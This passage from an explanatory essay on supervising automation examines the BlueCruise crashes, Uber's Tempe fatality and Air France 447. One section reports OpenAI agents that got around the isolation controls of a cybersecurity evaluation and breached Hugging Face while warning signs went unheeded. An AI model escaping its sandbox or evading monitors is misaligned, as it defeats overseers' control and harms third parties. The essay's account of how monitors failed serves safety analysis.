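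The NTSB concluded that both situations were probably beyond what the collision-avoidance systems could handle. It is harder to establish whether they were also out-of-distribution for a learned model, because the NTSB does not describe how Ford's suppliers trained the vision software, and the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles by design. It is safer to say that the cars met a known limit of the system, which the drivers may not have known about.

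#### A glance that restarted the timer

In San Antonio, the road was straight and lit, and the driver had a clear view of the stopped Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of him, in a car without cruise control, changed lanes quickly and avoided the Honda. She estimated that the crash came 5 to 15 seconds later.

The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. A camera on the steering column tracked his gaze, and the car alerted him whenever he looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time. He received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The table shows where he looked in the last five seconds.

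| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

The monitoring system classified the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Its five-second timer restarted whenever it detected a look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without ever receiving an alert.

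Such short glances are of little use for recognising a stationary vehicle. In the earlier driving example, a driver could see a vehicle's image growing only when it grew faster than 0.17 degrees per second. On the same assumptions, the Honda's image would have reached that rate 4.3 seconds before impact, and the driver would have had to brake hard no later than 2.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. He looked at the road once between those two points, for 0.4 seconds. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on and could have given him an earlier cue. Steering around the Honda instead of braking would also have left him more time to react.

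People are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. The NTSB cites experiments in which people watched very short clips of driving scenes. When half of the scenes contained a hazard, people needed less than half a second to detect most of the hazards. When only 1% did, they missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. A driver on a quiet motorway at 9:48 p.m. similarly has little reason to expect a hazard.

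A different rule would have treated the San Antonio driver as distracted. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, asks for a warning once a driver's glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimated that this driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash.

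The NTSB attributes his behaviour to overreliance on the automation and complacency. A missed hazard alone would not justify that diagnosis (see the discussion of optimal checking), but here the gaze records show directly how little he checked. Investigators could not have learned this from his own account, because he told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road", although he acknowledged that he might have glanced at the screen.

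#### A phone in front of the windscreen

For the last five seconds before impact, the monitoring system classified the Philadelphia driver's gaze as directed at the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators tested whether this could have fooled the system by seating another person in the same position in a car of the same model. When he looked at a phone held there, the system consistently recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. The camera points at the driver's face from behind the steering wheel, so it can't see an object between the wheel and the road. The design treated the direction of a driver's gaze as evidence of attention to the road, but a driver in this position could look towards the road while attending to a phone.

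The driver was also impaired. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. She had cannabis in her blood as well, which may have worsened her impairment. Ford did not design its monitoring system to detect alcohol or cannabis.

Her speed reduced whatever chance she had to react. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph through roadworks with a limit of 45. The shape of the road allowed a clear view of the stopped cars for about five seconds at her speed, or nearly eight at the limit. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier example, would have to start braking 2.3 seconds before it would otherwise reach them. That leaves 2.8 seconds to notice the danger, understand it and react, compared with 6.5 seconds at the speed limit.

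She may have had less time than that, because the Genesis ahead may have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved. The Genesis driver avoided them but lost control and hit the barriers, so her case doesn't show that the hazard was easy to handle. Her swerve would still have given an attentive driver behind her a strong sign of danger.

#### Who else could have acted

The drivers had only seconds to act, but Ford had had years and could, for example, have tied the cruising speed to the speed limit. A speed-limiting version of the cruise control existed, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it as much as 20 mph above the limit. They could also switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although neither of these drivers had.

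The NTSB recommended that Ford close these gaps in new vehicles and redesign its driver monitoring to count repeated short glances and detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. It also asked the US road-safety regulator to require such monitoring in all new cars with this kind of automation.

From September 2029, a US rule will require emergency braking on most new cars to avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night. At higher speeds, the braking only has to activate. The NTSB calculates that if a car travelling at 74 mph began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. The agency cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

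### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software made a mistake. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system's design did not account for pedestrians who crossed away from a marked crossing.

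The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before impact. The software then changed how it classified her, as the table shows.

| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown object | Predicted either no movement or travel along the next lane |
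| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised a hazard and held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road, although its sensors had tracked her the whole way.

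The changing labels, which resemble disagreement within an ensemble of models, were a sign of trouble that needed no separate detector. The software did not use them to trigger a warning, so the operator heard no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. KQED reported from the preliminary findings that the car's own emergency braking was also switched off. For most of the last second, only the operator could have braked.

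The NTSB found that the operator's mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that she looked up at the road about one second before impact. Just Auto gives the car's speed at first detection as 43 mph. From that speed, the car would have had to start braking hard, at the rate used earlier, about 1.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have been able to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

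Uber could have discovered the distraction well before that night. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. The company had also reduced the crew from two people to one. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes. Uber later returned to two operators, kept the car's built-in emergency braking on during tests and removed the one-second delay.

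This case is the closest of those discussed here to an out-of-distribution input, but the NTSB's finding concerns what the developers designed for, so it does not establish how many people pushing bicycles were in the training data.

### The wrong response on Air France 447

The loss of Air France Flight 447 is relevant because the crew knew at once that something was wrong, intervened, and made the situation worse. The accident did not involve a learned model. The autopilot followed rules that engineers had written, and it disconnected as they had intended.

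On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at about 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings conflicted, so the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 UTC and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with less protection against a stall.

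In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. To respond safely to the missing airspeed, the crew only needed to hold the nose and the engine power at known settings until the readings returned, which happened within about a minute.

After the autopilot disconnected on Air France flight 447, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. According to the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall, and neither did the captain, who returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

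AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's description of the crew's part in the accident as "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

There were many cues, but they were hard to interpret, and the stall warning was misleading. It stopped when the measured airspeed became very low, because the computers treated the data behind it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action appeared to trigger the warning and the wrong one appeared to stop it.

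In terms of situation awareness, the crew perceived that they had lost their airspeed readings but did not understand what the aircraft was doing. This is an extreme form of the out-of-the-loop problem, made harder because the automation handed over control just as its own instruments failed. The copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. Bainbridge had warned about this lack of practice in 1983.

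The BEA recommended more training in manual flying and in stalls, including at high altitude. It also asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle at which the wings meet the air, which would have shown the stall directly.

This offers a limited lesson for supervising a learned model. When an OOD detector hands control to a person, that person still needs to know what has failed, what still works and which action is safe in the meantime.

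### OpenAI's agents and the week before discovery

Nobody needed to react within seconds during the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models, running under reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and reached Hugging Face's systems.

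On 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public, OpenAI found out that its own agents were probably responsible. It disclosed this the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the discovery when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some of its credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face had therefore acted on the evidence before OpenAI, which was supervising the agents, understood it.

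#### Monitoring without action

CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article about the company's technical report, states that the behaviour behind the July intrusion emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. Operators can fail to act on a sign even when detection works.

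The technical report by OpenAI (2026) concludes that the automatic guardrails in the company's public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. This suggests that a suitable check existed but was not used in the evaluation. One possible reason is that a test of hacking skill would constantly set off an ordinary hacking alarm. Staff who expect alarming behaviour in a test also have less reason to investigate when they see it.

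OpenAI plans better monitoring and alerting, automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and a more centralised process for responding to incidents, which all point to the same weaknesses. The centralised process matters because a warning that reaches a research team protects no one unless somebody on that team knows whom to tell and who can stop the run.

Operators could not realistically have read everything the agents exchanged. METR, an independent research organisation that studied the agents' behaviour, counted more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person would need about eight days without sleep to read them. Operators therefore needed some form of automatic selection, and could then see only what it selected.

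The evidence about the crucial week, when OpenAI had not yet discovered what had happened, comes mainly from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their study did not cover that week.

#### Was it a distribution shift?

The evaluation may have given the agents opportunities that were absent from their training, which would be a distribution shift. But the behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment since May, which makes it less likely that something new in July caused it. OpenAI describes the incident as a failure of alignment as much as a failure of security. In an alignment failure, a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and this can happen even on inputs exactly like its training data.

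The published evidence doesn't settle the question. There is a stronger case that the agents left their operational design domain, the conditions their designers intended them for. Running models with reduced safeguards is defensible only while they are cut off from the outside world, and these agents no longer were. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might not have flagged the agents' tasks, but a check for connections to outside systems would have tested whether the agents were still isolated.

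### Hindsight and the cases nobody reports

A reader of an accident report knows from the start which cue mattered, but the people involved had to pick it out from many others, most of which meant nothing. The changing labels in Tempe look like an obvious warning because the reader knows that the table ends with a death. To judge whether label changes would have made a useful alarm, an engineer would need to know how often they happened on uneventful drives. If they happened every few minutes, an operator would soon have learned to ignore the alarm.

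Hindsight also affects judgements about what an attentive person would have done. The NTSB's conclusion that the San Antonio driver had enough time is plausible, because the woman ahead of him avoided the same Honda. But she is only one driver, and investigators cannot rerun the crash to see how many other attentive drivers would have avoided it.

Investigators select cases because something went badly wrong, which makes it hard to infer causes from what the cases have in common. Suppose that drivers were looking away from the road in 80% of crashes with this kind of automation. If drivers look away 40% of the time in general, a crash is six times as likely when they look away. If they look away 80% of the time in general, the crash figure is no evidence that looking away matters. Crash reports don't show how often drivers look away in general, so investigators can't tell from the reports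 alone which case applies.

Crashes that involve partial automation are hard to count. US manufacturers have to report the serious ones, but only if they know about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. The NTSB thinks much of this gap is due to how the companies learn of crashes, since most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars sent automatically.

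Nobody counts the times when a driver noticed a stationary vehicle and braked, so the two BlueCruise crashes can't show how often drivers fail to react in time. Investigators would have written the same report whether drivers using BlueCruise had reacted in time to 998 of 1,000 such vehicles (99.8%) or to eight of ten (80%).

The investigation of Flight 447 partly filled this gap, because the BEA also examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar aircraft had temporarily lost their airspeed readings in comparable conditions. Those crews kept control, although not all of them followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Losing the readings was therefore dangerous but usually survivable, which investigators could not have learned from the crash alone.
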